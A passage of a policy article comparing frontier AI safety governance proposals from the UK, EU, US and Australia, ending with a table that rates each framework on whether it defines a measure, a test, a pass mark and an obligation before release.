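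OpenAI could address most of these points by publishing its metrics, sample sizes and limits before testing the next model, while keeping the test questions secret.

### What official bodies say is missing

The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because dangers now appear during development. The institute wants to help developers establish best practice, without imposing requirements, that could later become formal standards.

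The institute's ability to test models depends on voluntary agreements. In October, it was evaluating recent models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also reports that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. A government can't make testing a condition of release if developers may refuse to supply their models.

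In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for a law to end this dependence. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. The gaps, listed in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, fall into four groups.

| What is missing | The committee's gaps |
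|---|---|
| A limit | Definitions of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds |
| A test | Legal powers to access models; independent verification of safety claims; compulsory, independently examined assessments before high-risk systems are deployed |
| Control over development and release | Sufficient controls on training, testing, internal use and containment; powers to restrict or halt unsafe work; safeguards for models whose release can't be reversed |
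| Accountability | Compulsory reports of incidents and near-misses; adequate liability and redress; protection for whistleblowers |

Under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could pause dangerous training, block a release or suspend a service. This is better than letting each company set its own threshold and judge whether it has met it. The report doesn't specify the limits it calls for, so ministers would still have to define "unacceptable" in terms a laboratory can test.

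Models with openly published weights need to meet stricter criteria before release because, as the committee notes, nobody can reliably recall the weights once people have copied them. A regulator could allow a small trial of a model that runs only on the developer's computers and stop the trial if problems appeared, but this isn't possible when anyone can download the weights.

The EU's ethics group and its chief scientific advisers took a similar view of irreversible decisions in a joint statement on 16 November, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. It recommends stronger testing and human oversight for AI uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse, while lower-risk uses could proceed faster. It also says Europe should be able to evaluate systems independently of the companies and foreign actors that develop them. It calls safety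 and security "absolute prerequisites" for development and deployment, but no one can judge whether a system meets them until the required levels are defined.

A US proposal from the same month, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), identifies the lack of a "common measuring stick" as the first problem to solve. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would create a hazard scale within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as federal examiners do at large banks.

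The proposal models the scale on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. The nuclear comparison is limited because the Department of Energy grades nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, and AI has no equivalent measure. The computing power used in training is easy to count, but a small model trained on dangerous biology could pose more risk than a larger general one. Biosafety levels mostly specify laboratory practices and equipment, so they are closer to a process standard than to a limit on how often a pathogen escapes.

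A government scale would still improve on separate company scales. OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer rate the same ability differently, and customers would know which safeguards each rating required. The proposal would in effect turn capability thresholds into public rules. It would also need tests of whether the required safeguards work, with a maximum failure rate for each safeguard.

Australia is planning compulsory rules too. On 10 November, the government announced that frontier AI companies would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement included neither draft legislation nor thresholds for deciding which models the rules would cover.

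OpenAI has called for international standards that define good evidence and minimum rigour for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. These companies know more than most governments about testing general-purpose models, and a shared test would make their results easier to compare. But they would be writing rules for their own products, so a public authority should set the limits that the body's tests enforce.

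### The four questions

Developers and governments have defined ways to decide whether to release a model, but they haven't agreed on a common pass mark for controllability, security or predictability.

| | Defined quantity? | Test procedure? | Pass mark? | Obligation before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Partly: levels of dangerous ability | Yes: capability tests | Company leaders judge whether safeguards are sufficient | Under OpenAI's own policy; some laws require developers to follow their published frameworks |
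| EU code of practice | The company chooses measurable risk tiers | Partly: evaluations are compulsory, but the company chooses much of the method | The company sets it | Yes for signatories; others must show compliance another way |
| California's SB 53 | Severity of harm, without a probability | The company describes its own | None | Developers must publish a framework and follow it |
| White House accord | None reported | Partly: an external auditor | None reported | No; it is voluntary |
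| Brundage and colleagues' audits | Levels of confidence in the audit | Yes: examination of the company and its systems | No common level for safety | No; it is a proposal |
| OpenAI's staged reviews | Partly: for example, time to stop and changes in behaviour | Partly published | Reviewers judge | Under OpenAI's own rules |
| US hazard scale | Agencies would define it | Agencies would have to develop it | Agencies would set safeguards for each level | No; it is a proposal |
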